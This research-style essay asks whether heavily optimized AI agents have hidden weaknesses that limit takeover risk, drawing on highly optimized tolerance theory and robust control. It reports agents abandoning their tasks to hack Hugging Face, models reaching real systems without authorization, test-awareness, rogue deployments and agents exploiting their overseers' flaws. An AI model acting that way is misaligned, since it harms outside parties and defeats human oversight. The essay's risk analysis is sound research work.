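# Do Highly Optimized AI Agents Have Hidden Weaknesses That Limit Takeover Risk?

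## The claim and the four conditions it depends on

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps, usually by running a large language model that can use tools such as a web browser or command line. Developers make agents capable through optimization, a training process that repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers to raise the agent's score on a large collection of tasks. Engineers and biologists have long noticed that systems heavily optimized to withstand one set of problems often fail badly when they meet another. Researchers who study AI risk have asked whether agents follow the same pattern, and whether that is a reason to worry less about agents taking control from people.

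In its strongest form, the claim is that an agent able to threaten human control would require very heavy optimization, which improves a system where training puts pressure on it and leaves the rest to chance. Carlson and Doyle's theory of highly optimized tolerance is one account of why. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (Marković and Gros, 2013) surveys it among other explanations of rare large events. An attempt to seize control would be unprecedented and far outside the conditions that shaped the agent, and the people resisting it would have every motive to look for a flaw. The conclusion is that the agent would have severe weaknesses where they would do the most harm to its attempt, making a takeover less likely than its abilities suggest. This is a stronger claim than that all machines break, because the agent's ability and weakness are supposed to have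 the same origin, in which case more training of the same kind would not cure the weakness.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lays out the usual argument for AI risk in three steps: very capable AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be bad for people, and the systems will be able to take control of the future. The fragility claim concerns the third step. Grace also questions that step, but on different grounds, such as that human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and cooperation, so a Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water. That objection is about how much power intelligence gives an agent. Someone who argues from fragility can accept that an agent is as powerful as its intelligence suggests and still doubt that it would perform reliably during a takeover attempt.

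A takeover here means that AI systems gain lasting control over the future against people's will, and people can no longer reverse it. Similarly, shop owners who hire a manager keep control until they can no longer dismiss the manager, who by then holds the lease, the bank accounts and the keys, and no court will take the owners' side. An AI system that shut down a stock exchange for a day would do great harm, but that would not be a takeover.

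A disturbance is any event or input, accidental or deliberate, that can stop a system from working properly. A pothole is a disturbance for a cyclist, and so is a stick that someone pushes through the spokes.

Average-case performance is how well a system does across the disturbances it can expect, weighted by how often each occurs. Worst-case performance is how well it does on the disturbance that hurts it most. If L(x) is the loss from disturbance x and p(x) is the probability of meeting it, the average-case loss is the sum of p(x)L(x) over all x, and the worst-case loss is the largest L(x). For example, a commuter's highway route might take 25 minutes on most mornings but three hours when a truck overturns in the tunnel, while the back road always takes 40 minutes. The highway is better on average but much worse in the worst case.

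A system is robust yet fragile if it withstands the disturbances that shaped it but is very sensitive to others. For example, a lawn sown only with the grass that best survives drought stays green through dry summers, but one fungus can kill it.

### Competence and restraint

An unexpected disturbance can lower the risk of takeover if it damages an agent's competence. Takeover requires competence, so an agent that misreads its situation or commits to a losing plan may fail at it. But a disturbance can raise the risk if it damages the agent's restraint instead, because the agent then stops behaving well while keeping its skill, and may attempt a takeover.

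Examples of both appeared in 2026. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates advanced AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved. It also occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. These results show uneven competence, but they are only weak evidence for the fragility claim. The errors came on very difficult work, where failure reflects a limit of ability, while the claim is about an agent that fails at something well within its apparent ability because the circumstances are strange.

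The most striking loss of restraint came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes an outside investigation of the episode. About 1,200 separate agents, each with its own task, found a shared message board. About 700 of them set their tasks aside and joined the attack, including more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week and reached the files they were after. The agents remained competent under conditions in which they lost their restraint. This result may not generalize, because an agent that loses both its restraint and its competence leaves little to investigate.

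A murkier case is the set of four incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude models, running without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, gained unauthorized access to the real systems of outside parties. Their instructions placed them in a simulation with no internet access, and a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Whatever restraint the models had toward real targets depended on a description of their surroundings, and the description was false. The incidents also show how far apart average and worst case can lie. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe as these four. (Four in 481 million is not a failure rate, because most of those transcripts offered no opportunity for such a failure.)

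The fragility argument, if sound, applies to restraint as well as skill. Developers train both in much the same way, on a finite range of situations, so if training leaves severe weaknesses outside that range, there is no obvious reason for them to affect only competence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's August assessment of the dangers from its own models, covers this problem under "context-dependent misalignment", meaning bad aims or behavior that appear only in some circumstances, which it treats separately from the pervasive kind. It lists among its limitations that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

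### Four conditions

For a weakness to stop a takeover, four things have to be true, each supposing those before it:

1. The agent has a severe weakness in something the takeover requires.
2. Someone or something triggers that weakness during the attempt.
3. The agent has not repaired the weakness, or found a way around it, before then.
4. The resulting failure leaves people in control.

Any of these can fail while the rest look secure.

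A severe weakness may not exist, or may not matter. Training over a wide enough range of situations might leave only small flaws, and a large flaw can be in a skill that isn't needed to take control. The evidence can also mislead, because weaknesses are easiest to find in systems with little ability to threaten anyone. Grace imagines a machine built from a huge number of fixed reflexes that reliably tidies a house, and notes that nobody should expect it to pursue tidiness reliably in new situations. Such a machine is fragile but harmless, so the claim matters only if severe weaknesses also persist in agents that can improvise.

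A weakness that does survive may still never be triggered. People may be unaware of the flaw or of the attempt, and an agent that plans ahead has some choice over when and where to act. The Hugging Face episode illustrates the role of chance, though it concerns weaknesses in restraint. Most of the agents OpenAI was testing at the time never came across the message board, so whatever weakness it exposed in the others went untested in them. A trigger is much more likely if ordinary surprises are enough than if it takes a deliberate attacker who has studied the agent.

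An agent might also work around or repair its weaknesses. It could avoid situations that expose a known flaw, hand the affected work to another system, or test copies of itself to find a flaw and then train it away. That last option depends on how well AI systems can do AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's models as of mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research and development, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Crossing that threshold doesn't mean an agent can find and fix its own blind spots, but it does suggest that nobody should assume a weakness will persist.

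People may lose control even if a takeover attempt fails. An agent might fail after disabling the systems people need to recover, or one agent might fail while hundreds of others carry on. The risk therefore depends a good deal on when the failure happens and how many agents share the flaw.

A weakness stops a takeover attempt with probability p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄, where p₁ is the chance that a severe weakness exists, p₂ is the chance that something triggers it during the attempt, p₃ is the chance that it is still unrepaired at that moment, and p₄ is the chance that the resulting failure leaves people in control. The chances multiply because each one assumes that the earlier conditions hold. If R is an estimate of takeover risk that ignores such weaknesses, the corrected estimate is R × (1 − p₁p₂p₃p₄). Even if each condition has a 70 percent chance, a figure chosen only to show the arithmetic,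 the product is about 24 percent, and a takeover risk of 10 percent falls only to about 7.6 percent. At 50 percent each, the product is about 6 percent, and the same risk falls to about 9.4 percent.

The formula counts only the ways in which a weakness helps people, so it omits every case where the weakness makes an agent's restraint fail. R must also exclude the effects of the weaknesses. A forecaster who based R on watching agents fumble long tasks has already counted some of their fragility, and would count it again by applying the formula. Anyone using the claim therefore has to test each condition separately, since a convincing answer on one is very little evidence about the others.

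### Why the question matters now

At present the main support for a low estimate comes instead from what agents cannot yet do. In its *Risk Report* for February to July 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026, a commentary for security specialists). In October METR published an outside review of that part of the report by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to safeguards or to training for good behavior. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its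 methods would have detected a higher risk. Their agreement was also tentative because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, in a review they described as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

A judgment of this kind lasts only as long as the limits do. Low-risk verdicts have relied on these limits for a while, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) did for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from misaligned actions by a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident without weeks of public use that had brought no major incident. Those weeks provide some average-case evidence, but ordinary requests reveal little about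 what a model does in the rare situation where a takeover would be possible. METR also worried that the alignment assessment's results were weaker because the model recognized when it was being tested.

The limits are also changing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It forecast that rogue deployments, in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission, would become substantially more robust within months. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) cites an independent monitoring group's analysis that AI development at Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic says one limitation of its assessment is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Cotra (2026),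 in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even over a few months.

Developers work directly to overcome limits on agents' abilities, and every new model reduces those limits. The fragility claim is interesting because it concerns a weakness that optimization itself produces. Such a weakness would remain after the limits were gone, and might offer some reassurance about agents far more capable than those of 2026.

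Whether a highly capable agent would have such a weakness is disputed. Stephen Casper's Achilles Heel hypothesis holds, roughly, that severe weaknesses may persist at any level of ability. Others expect capable systems to get rid of them, because a flaw that loses contests is worth fixing and a very able agent would be good at fixing it. A third view is that weaknesses add danger. People already use AI systems to train and watch other AI systems, and in some of the scenarios that Adam Gleave and Euan McLean describe, the agent exploits the flaws in its overseers.

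## How protection against common disturbances leaves rare ones dangerous

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle try to explain why power grids, computer networks and living things survive so much yet sometimes collapse over something small. Their answer, highly optimized tolerance (HOT), is that optimization can create a weakness. Protection is limited, so a system does best on average when most of its protection goes to common disturbances. That leaves little for rare ones, which therefore do far more damage when they occur.

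### A forest with known sparks

Their illustration is an imaginary forest on a grid of 32 by 32 sites, each of which either holds a tree or is empty. A single spark lands on one site. If the site is empty, nothing happens. If it holds a tree, the fire spreads to the trees directly above, below, left and right, then to their neighbors, until it has burned the whole connected cluster. An unbroken line of empty sites therefore acts as a firebreak.

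The aim is to maximize the yield, which is the share of the grid that still holds trees after the spark, averaged over the places where the spark might land. The yield is Y = ρ − ⟨f⟩, where ρ is the share of sites with trees before the spark and ⟨f⟩ is the average share of the grid that burns. Planting every site makes ρ equal to 1, but then any spark burns everything and the yield is zero. A checkerboard pattern isolates every tree, so a spark burns at most one, but half the land stays empty and the yield cannot exceed 0.5.

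When trees are planted at random on a very large grid, clusters stay small as long as trees fill less than about 59 percent of the sites. Above this critical density, a single cluster stretches across the whole forest, and a spark that hits any part of it burns all of it. Adding more trees then lowers the yield, which falls toward zero as the forest fills up.

Someone who knows where sparks tend to land can do much better. Carlson and Doyle made sparks common in the top left corner and increasingly rare away from it. The chance of a spark at site (i, j), counting from that corner, is proportional to 2^−(u² + v²), with u = (1 + i/32)/0.4 and v = (0.5 + j/32)/0.2. A spark is therefore more than 10²⁰ times as likely in the top left corner as in the bottom right. They then built a forest one tree at a time, planting each tree at the site that gave the highest expected yield. This procedure looks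 at only a tiny fraction of the possible layouts, but it reached yields above 0.9.

The firebreaks in these forests are concentrated in the top left, where sparks are common, and divide that corner into small patches. A break takes up the same amount of land anywhere, but it prevents more damage there. The patches become larger toward the bottom right, because a break there would certainly remove trees but would almost never contain a fire.

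This result depends on sparks being more likely in some places than others. If a spark is equally likely everywhere, the best layout on a large grid has equal patches and neglects no region. On the 32 by 32 grid, the best set of straight breaks is then two empty rows and two empty columns, which make nine patches of 100 trees and give a yield of about 0.79. The gap between 0.79 and 0.9 comes partly from the freer layouts that Carlson and Doyle's procedure allows and partly from knowing where sparks are most likely to fall.

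The layout depends on that knowledge, so the forest is vulnerable if the knowledge is wrong or the layout is badly built. If a tree is planted on one empty site in a firebreak, fire spreads through that site into the next patch. A change that small doesn't affect the distribution of fire sizes in a random forest. A change in where sparks fall is worse. If the layout was optimized for a bell-shaped distribution of sparks and sparks instead fall evenly on the same layout, large fires become more common than small ones, with a fire's frequency rising in proportion to its size.

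At a given density, the optimized forest's expected fires are much smaller than a random forest's. Even when sparks fall in a pattern it wasn't designed for, it will usually lose fewer trees than an equally dense random forest, since at 90 percent density nearly every tree in a random forest belongs to one cluster. The optimized forest is fragile compared with its own usual performance. An AI agent could likewise perform far below its usual standard and still outperform the people trying to stop it.

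Carlson and Doyle list four features of HOT systems. Such a system performs well and withstands the uncertainties it was designed for. It is extremely sensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances. It has a specialized structure that random assembly would almost never produce. The sizes of its failures follow a power law, so very large failures are rare but not negligible. Carlson and Doyle consider the power law the least important of the four, although much of the later debate was about it.

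### The contrast with self-organized criticality

Physicists already had a popular explanation for power laws that requires no design, self-organized criticality, which Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed in 1987. In the classical forest-fire version, which *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) compares with HOT, a tree sprouts on every empty site with the same fixed probability. Regrowth adds trees and fires remove them until the forest settles near a critical density. At that density, clusters of trees come in every size, so a spark may burn one tree or a cluster that spans the whole forest.

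Both theories predict occasional huge fires. In a self-organized forest, which looks much the same everywhere, these fires come from chance connections between trees, while in a HOT forest they come from places where protection was not worthwhile. A HOT forest's firebreaks are spaced unevenly, following the pattern of expected sparks. The HOT forest is also much denser, and it shows power laws over a range of densities, while a random forest shows them only at the critical density.

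The theories also differ on what happens when the surroundings change. Moving the sparks to the neglected corner of a HOT forest makes a large difference, while moving them between regions of a random forest makes none on average, because no region has special protection. Carlson and Doyle use this as a test, in which a system is probably HOT if its behavior changes radically after a small rearrangement, a change in its surroundings, or the replacement of a specialized part with a more random one. The fragility argument about AI agents depends on their having weaknesses of the HOT kind.

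### Dividing a fixed budget of protection

A defect of the forest model is that firebreaks take up almost no land on a large grid, as Manning, Carlson and Doyle point out in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*. A straight break across a grid N sites wide uses N of its N² sites, or 1/N of the land. That is about 3 percent when N is 32, but only 0.01 percent when N is 10,000. On the larger grid, a break at every hundredth row and column uses about 2 percent of the land and limits any fire to about a ten-thousandth of the forest, wherever the spark lands, so rare sparks are as harmless as common ones.

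Real firebreaks cost money to cut and maintain, so this result reflects a flaw in the model and doesn't apply to real forests. But it does show that the danger from rare disturbances depends on protection being scarce. If there is enough protection for every area, optimization doesn't leave any area neglected.

Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, make the scarcity explicit. They drop the map and give the designer a fixed budget to divide among disturbances. Disturbance i occurs with probability pᵢ, and the designer spends an amount rᵢ on protection against it. In a simplified form of their model, the resulting loss is

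lᵢ = rᵢ^(−b).

The number b sets how quickly protection reduces the loss. If b is 1, doubling the protection halves the loss, and if b is 2, doubling it cuts the loss to a quarter. A forest corresponds to b = 2, because twice the length of firebreak divides a square of land into patches a quarter of the size. (Doyle and Carlson's own formula also contains constants that bring the loss to zero at full protection, but these do not affect the best way to divide the budget.)

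The designer wants the smallest expected loss,

J = Σ pᵢlᵢ = Σ pᵢrᵢ^(−b), with Σ rᵢ = R,

where R is the total budget. Suppose the designer has found the best division. Then moving a little protection from one disturbance to another cannot reduce J, which means that the last bit of protection must save the same expected loss everywhere. The saving per unit is the negative of the derivative of pᵢrᵢ^(−b), so for every disturbance

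b pᵢrᵢ^(−b−1) = λ,

where λ is one number shared by all of them, known as a Lagrange multiplier. Solving for rᵢ shows that rᵢ is proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+b)), and the budget fixes the remaining constant:

rᵢ = R pᵢ^(1/(1+b)) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/(1+b)).

The more common a disturbance is, the more protection it gets, but protection grows more slowly than frequency. With b = 1, a disturbance that is 100 times as common gets 10 times the protection.

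The power law follows directly. Since lᵢ = rᵢ^(−b), the optimal loss is proportional to pᵢ^(−b/(1+b)). Turning this around gives

pᵢ ∝ lᵢ^(−(1+1/b)).

With b = 1, a disturbance that causes ten times the loss is a hundredth as likely. Data on disasters usually record how often losses reach at least a certain size, which includes the probabilities of all larger losses. When the possible losses are close enough together, adding these probabilities reduces the exponent's magnitude by one, so the chance of a loss of at least l falls as l^(−1/b).

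The exponent depends on the details of the model, and Manning and colleagues compare three versions. In d dimensions, the fixed-budget model gives an exponent of 1/d if the losses are densely sampled. A model in which protection varies smoothly from place to place gives 1 + 1/d. A third, which places sharp cuts along a line, gives 2 for small losses and 1 for large ones. For a two-dimensional forest, raising the minimum fire size tenfold makes such a fire about a third as likely in the budget model and about a thirtieth as likely in the smooth model.

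Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved the smooth version of the forest model exactly. They found an exponent of 3/2 in two dimensions, compared with about 1 in Carlson and Doyle's simulations and 1/2 in others' measurements of real fires. They also found that the power law depends on the designer caring only about the average, since a risk-averse designer would make the largest fires much rarer.

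*Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle's derivation produces a power law only because it assumes three others. This objection has some force against HOT as an explanation of power laws, because the theory does assume the power law lᵢ = rᵢ^(−b). It is much weaker against the account of fragility. If every disturbance responds to protection in the same way, and each extra unit of protection helps less than the one before, the best division of the budget still leaves the rarer disturbances with the larger losses, whether or not those losses follow a power law.

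### A worked example with three disturbances

Suppose b is 1, the total budget is 1, and three disturbances have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Protection is then proportional to the square roots of these probabilities, which are 0.949, 0.300 and 0.100. Each disturbance's share of the budget is its square root divided by the sum of all three, 1.349, and the loss it causes is 1 divided by that share.

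| Disturbance | Probability | Share of protection | Loss if it occurs | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0.703 | 1.42 | 1.279 |
| Occasional | 0.09 | 0.222 | 4.50 | 0.405 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 0.074 | 13.49 | 0.135 |

The expected loss is 1.82. An equal split gives each disturbance a third of the budget and a loss of 3 in every case, so optimization reduces the expected loss by about 39 percent. Someone who looked only at the average would see no problem with the rare disturbance, because it accounts for just 7 percent of the expected loss. (Splitting the budget in direct proportion to probability would be a mistake. It leaves the rare disturbance with a hundredth of the protection and a loss of 100, and the expected loss is 3, no better than an equal split.)

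If the three disturbances become equally likely and the designer does not adjust, the optimized design loses 6.47 on average, more than twice as much as the equal split. If an opponent chooses the disturbance, the optimized design loses 13.49, while the equal split loses 3 whichever one is chosen.

Smaller errors in the expected frequencies do surprisingly little harm in this example. If the rare disturbance becomes more frequent and the common one correspondingly less so, the optimized design still beats the equal split until the rare disturbance reaches a probability of about 11 percent, eleven times what the designer expected. But an opponent who knows the weak spot can exploit it with a single well-chosen disturbance, however rare that disturbance normally is. Similarly, during a takeover attempt, ordinary surprises would have to differ greatly from an agent's training to trigger its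 weakness reliably, while an informed attacker could target the weakness directly.

Doyle and Carlson note that mistakes about probabilities are most dangerous for rare disturbances, which get the fewest resources, and that the resulting loss can approach the size of the largest possible event. A more finely tuned design performs better but may carry more risk. Some disturbances are missing from the designer's list, and Doyle and Carlson give new viruses and invasive species as examples. Existing protection may not work against these. In the formula, a disturbance with no protection causes an infinite loss, though in a real system the damage stops when nothing is left to lose.

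### Learning from too few sparks

The calculation so far assumes that the designer knows the true probabilities. In *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) studied optimization that relies on a small sample instead. They simulated the evolution of a population of 1,000 small forests, each on a 16 by 16 grid. In every generation, each forest produced two offspring, with occasional mutations that filled an empty site or emptied a full one. A forest died if its yield fell below 0.4, and the forests with the lowest yields also died whenever the population exceeded 1,000.

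Half of the original forests were "hares" and half were "tortoises", and both types faced the same sparks. A hare's fitness in each generation depended on what a single spark did to it, whereas a tortoise's fitness was its average yield over all possible sparks, weighted by their probabilities.

The hares lost their firebreaks in the regions where sparks were rare. A break there took up space in every generation and almost never helped, so hares without it usually did better. The hares dominated the population for long periods, until a spark landed in an unprotected region, pushed their yields below 0.4 and nearly wiped them out. They recovered only because the simulation reserved places for the best 50 forests of each type. When Zhou and colleagues removed these reserved places, one type quickly took over the whole population by luck. Tortoises lasted indefinitely after taking over, while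 hares eventually went extinct.

Both hares and tortoises accept larger losses from rare sparks because land for firebreaks is limited, and knowing more about the sparks would not change that. The hares have an additional weakness that comes from ignorance, which a fitness measure based on more sparks would have reduced. An AI agent might have both kinds of weakness. Broader training could remove a weakness caused by a shortage of examples, but if the cause is a limit on protection, it would mostly move the weakness somewhere else. The argument that fragility will persist in very capable agents relies mainly on this second kind.

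Competition made the problem worse in this simulation. The hares' poor protection helped them win while conditions stayed normal, so a long record of success was no evidence that they could survive a rare spark.

### Two mistakes in applying the theory

Optimization can produce a power law in a record of failures, but so can self-organized criticality and other mechanisms that Marković and Gros survey. A power law alone therefore doesn't establish that optimization was the cause. The causes are hard to tell apart in wildfires, for example. Doyle and Carlson compared their budget model with 4,284 fires on United States Fish and Wildlife Service lands between 1986 and 1995, and with b = 2 it matched the data closely. Yet they acknowledge that nobody had optimized the protection of those forests as a whole, and they report that recent fires have much the same exponents as historical fires in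 which people did not intervene.

Two explanations could reconcile this with HOT. Doyle and Carlson suggest that the geometry may be similar in wild forests, where a spreading fire stops at natural barriers. *Dynamic Resource Allocation in Disaster Response* describes a version in which ecological tradeoffs between growth and resilience take the place of a designer. Either might be right, but if managed and wild forests produce the same pattern, we cannot tell from the pattern alone which of them someone optimized. A power law in the failures of AI agents would be similarly weak evidence that training had caused those failures. The three-disturbance example also shows that a system can have a serious weakness but far too few kinds of failure to reveal a power law.

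The forest model also does not describe a real system. Carlson and Doyle stress that they did not intend it as a realistic picture of any particular system, and that it has very little to do with how people manage actual forests. Manning and colleagues likewise say that it has too many flaws to take literally, though they consider it useful for teaching.

The budget model also leaves out two things that would matter a great deal for an agent. It keeps the division of protection fixed, so the system cannot detect a new kind of disturbance and move protection toward it. It also assumes that protection against one disturbance does nothing against the others. Real protection often carries over, as when someone who learns to swim in a pool is also safer in a lake. If just a tenth of the protection against the common disturbance also worked against the rare one, the rare loss in the example would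 fall from 13.49 to about 6.9. If a third carried over, it would fall to about 3.2, close to the loss under the equal split.

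## Whether the tradeoff can be avoided, and at what price

In the three-disturbance example, the optimized design loses 13.49 to the rare disturbance because its designer cared only about the average loss. A designer with a different aim could divide the same budget differently and lose much less to that disturbance. Other weaknesses follow from a law that every design obeys, so they remain whatever the designer's aim. This difference matters for the fragility argument because a very capable agent, or its developers, could remove the first kind of weakness by accepting worse performance elsewhere.

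### Paying to avoid large losses

Gamblers face a version of this choice. A gambler who always bets to maximize the expected return is certain to go broke eventually, while one who accepts a lower return can avoid ruin. Newman and colleagues applied the same idea to the forest model. Instead of the average yield, their risk-averse forester maximizes the average of

u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α,

where s is the share of the forest that burns and α sets the forester's attitude to risk. At α = 1 this is the same as maximizing yield. At lower values, each additional loss counts for more than the one before, and when α is below 0, losing the whole forest counts as infinitely bad.

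Small fires in the resulting forests still follow the power law, but at α = −5 the law covers only about a fifth of the range of fire sizes, and no fire burns everything. On a 128 by 128 grid, maximizing yield gave an average of 0.904, compared with 0.900 at α = −3 and 0.888 at α = −5, so getting rid of the worst fires reduced the yield by less than 2 percent.

Newman and colleagues note that avoiding the tradeoff could reduce average performance more in other models, including Doyle and Carlson's fixed-budget model. The three-disturbance example gives some idea of how much more. If the designer minimizes the average squared loss, a loss of 10 counts 100 times as much as a loss of 1, and the best protection against each disturbance is proportional to the cube root of its probability instead of the square root. In general, if the designer raises losses to the power k, protection is proportional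 to pᵢ^(1/(1+kb)). Protection becomes more even as k grows and approaches the equal split, which has the smallest worst-case loss.

| What the designer minimizes | Common loss | Occasional loss | Rare loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1.42 | 4.50 | 13.49 | 1.82 |
| Average squared loss | 1.69 | 3.64 | 7.56 | 1.92 |
| Average cubed loss | 1.89 | 3.36 | 5.81 | 2.06 |
| Worst loss | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

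Squaring the losses cuts the worst loss by 44 percent and raises the expected loss by less than 6 percent. Full worst-case protection raises the expected loss by 65 percent compared with the original design.

In the original design, the last bit of protection reduces expected loss by the same amount everywhere. Moving a little protection toward the rare disturbance therefore barely raises the average loss, but it immediately reduces the loss when that disturbance occurs. Later moves raise the average loss more, because they take protection from places where it prevents more and more loss.

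Newman and colleagues also conjecture that risk-averse designs better withstand design flaws and changes in the sparks, because their largest patches are smaller. The example supports this for changes in how often each disturbance occurs. If the three disturbances become equally likely, the squared-loss design loses 4.29 on average, compared with 6.47 for the original.

Risk aversion does not protect against a disturbance that is missing from the designer's list. The equal split also covers only the disturbances on the list, and the loss it leaves from each one grows as the list gets longer. With 300 disturbances and the same budget, that loss is 300. Worst-case protection against everything anyone can imagine is hopeless in this model unless protection against one disturbance also works against others.

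### Optimal controllers with no margin for error

Control engineers ran into the problem of the missing disturbance in the 1970s. A feedback controller measures a system's behavior and adjusts it in response, as a thermostat does with a furnace. Theorists had high hopes for a method called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) design. Given a linear model of a system and the random noise acting on it, the method finds the controller that minimizes the average of squared error plus squared control effort.

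*Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* (Safonov and Fan, 1997) describes disappointing results when engineers tried LQG control on realistic problems. In simulations of moderately rough seas, an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft also had disappointing results, and it ended with a recommendation to modify the theoretical design using "common sense pragmatic techniques".

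LQG design minimizes the average squared error, so it already penalizes large errors disproportionately. This didn't protect against mistakes in the model, because the average covers only random noise. Engineers describe tolerance of such mistakes with a stability margin, which is how far the real system can differ from the model before errors grow without limit.

By 1976, P. K. Wong had proved that if the controller can measure the system's complete state, the optimal design tolerates control inputs that act at half their assumed strength or at any greater strength. Michael Safonov and Michael Athans extended the result to timing errors. In practice, a controller usually has to estimate the state from a few noisy measurements, and it wasn't clear whether any guarantee still held. John Doyle, who later developed HOT with Carlson, used a counterexample in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*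 (1978) to show that there are no guaranteed margins in this case.

The counterexample is a system with only two variables. Let m be the actual strength of the control action divided by the strength that the controller assumes. Doyle showed that the system is unstable unless

m < 1 + 1/(df), with f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Here q is the weight that the designer puts on errors relative to effort, and σ is the intensity of the noise that disturbs the system. If q and σ are both 1, the system becomes unstable once the control action is about 5.6 percent stronger than assumed. If both are 10,000, an excess of 0.01 percent is enough. A similar condition limits how much weaker the control action can be. Raising q to reduce errors improves the predicted performance, but the real system then tolerates less deviation from the assumed control action.

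An LQG controller may still be robust, but Doyle concluded that designers have to check the margins of each design because optimality doesn't guarantee that they are adequate. Similarly, if training maximized an agent's average score, that is no evidence that the agent is safe in a strange situation, but it doesn't prove that the agent has a severe weakness there either.

At the end of the paper, Doyle suggested one remedy, designing the controller as if the system had extra noise. Over the next few years this and other work grew into the field of robust control. In 1981 George Zames introduced what became H-infinity control, which minimizes the response to the worst disturbance of a given size. The following year Doyle introduced a measure of how large a combination of specified modeling errors a controller can withstand. Engineers could now specify a range of modeling errors and prove that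 a controller would tolerate all of them.

*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that H-infinity controllers, which are designed to withstand worst-case disturbances, tend to be too cautious in practice and often do much worse under ordinary noise. Lee and colleagues designed controllers for a mixture of random and worst-case disturbances, borrowing the idea from adversarial training in machine learning, where developers train a system on attacks so that it learns to withstand them. When the controller can measure the complete state, the loss in average performance is at most proportional to 1/(γ⁴ν). A smaller γ means more protection against the worst case, and ν measures how easily the controls can move the system in the direction where they have least influence. Halving γ therefore raises the upper limit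 on the loss sixteenfold. A system that is easy to steer in every direction loses little average performance when it is made robust, so the size of the tradeoff depends on the system.

Even these guarantees depend on which errors the designer allowed for. *Robust, Fragile, or Optimal* (Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1997) gives examples of optimal and robust controllers that fail after extremely small changes to their coefficients. The design methods allowed for errors in the system but assumed the controller would be built exactly as specified.

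### A limit that no controller escapes

Hendrik Bode showed in work published in 1945 that even a controller with a perfect model can't suppress disturbances at every frequency. Disturbances to an aircraft, for example, range from slow rocking in gusts (low frequency) to rapid vibration (high frequency). The sensitivity |S(ω)| at frequency ω is the size of the error with feedback divided by its size without feedback. Feedback removes 90 percent of the error when the sensitivity is 0.1 and triples the error when it is 3.

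If the system is stable without feedback, Bode's integral is

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0.

*Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) gives the conditions for the tradeoff. The loop must be linear, so that doubling the input doubles the response, and its behavior must not change over time. The controller must keep the system stable. At high frequencies, the loop's response must fall at least as fast as 1/ω², where ω is the frequency (it must have at least two more poles than zeros).

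The total area under the graph of ln|S| is conserved. Frequencies where feedback reduces errors contribute negative area, and an equal positive area must appear at frequencies where feedback makes errors worse. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another. Suppose a controller cuts sensitivity tenfold over one unit of frequency, which contributes an area of ln 0.1, or about −2.30. If it spreads the offsetting positive area evenly over two units, ln|S| is 1.15 there, and errors grow by a factor of about 3.2. Spreading it over ten units reduces the factor to about 1.26.

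If the system is unstable without feedback, the controller also has to repay an additional amount:

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = π Σ Re(pₖ).

Each pₖ is an unstable pole, representing a motion that grows as e^(pₖt) if nothing stops it, and Re(pₖ) is its growth rate. In the example, a single unstable pole at 0.5 raises the amount that must be offset from 2.30 to 3.87. Spread over the same two units, this larger amount amplifies errors by a factor of about 6.9. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) contains a similar theorem about how an unstable system responds to commands. Biologists have used this kind of limit to explain oscillations in how cells break down sugar.

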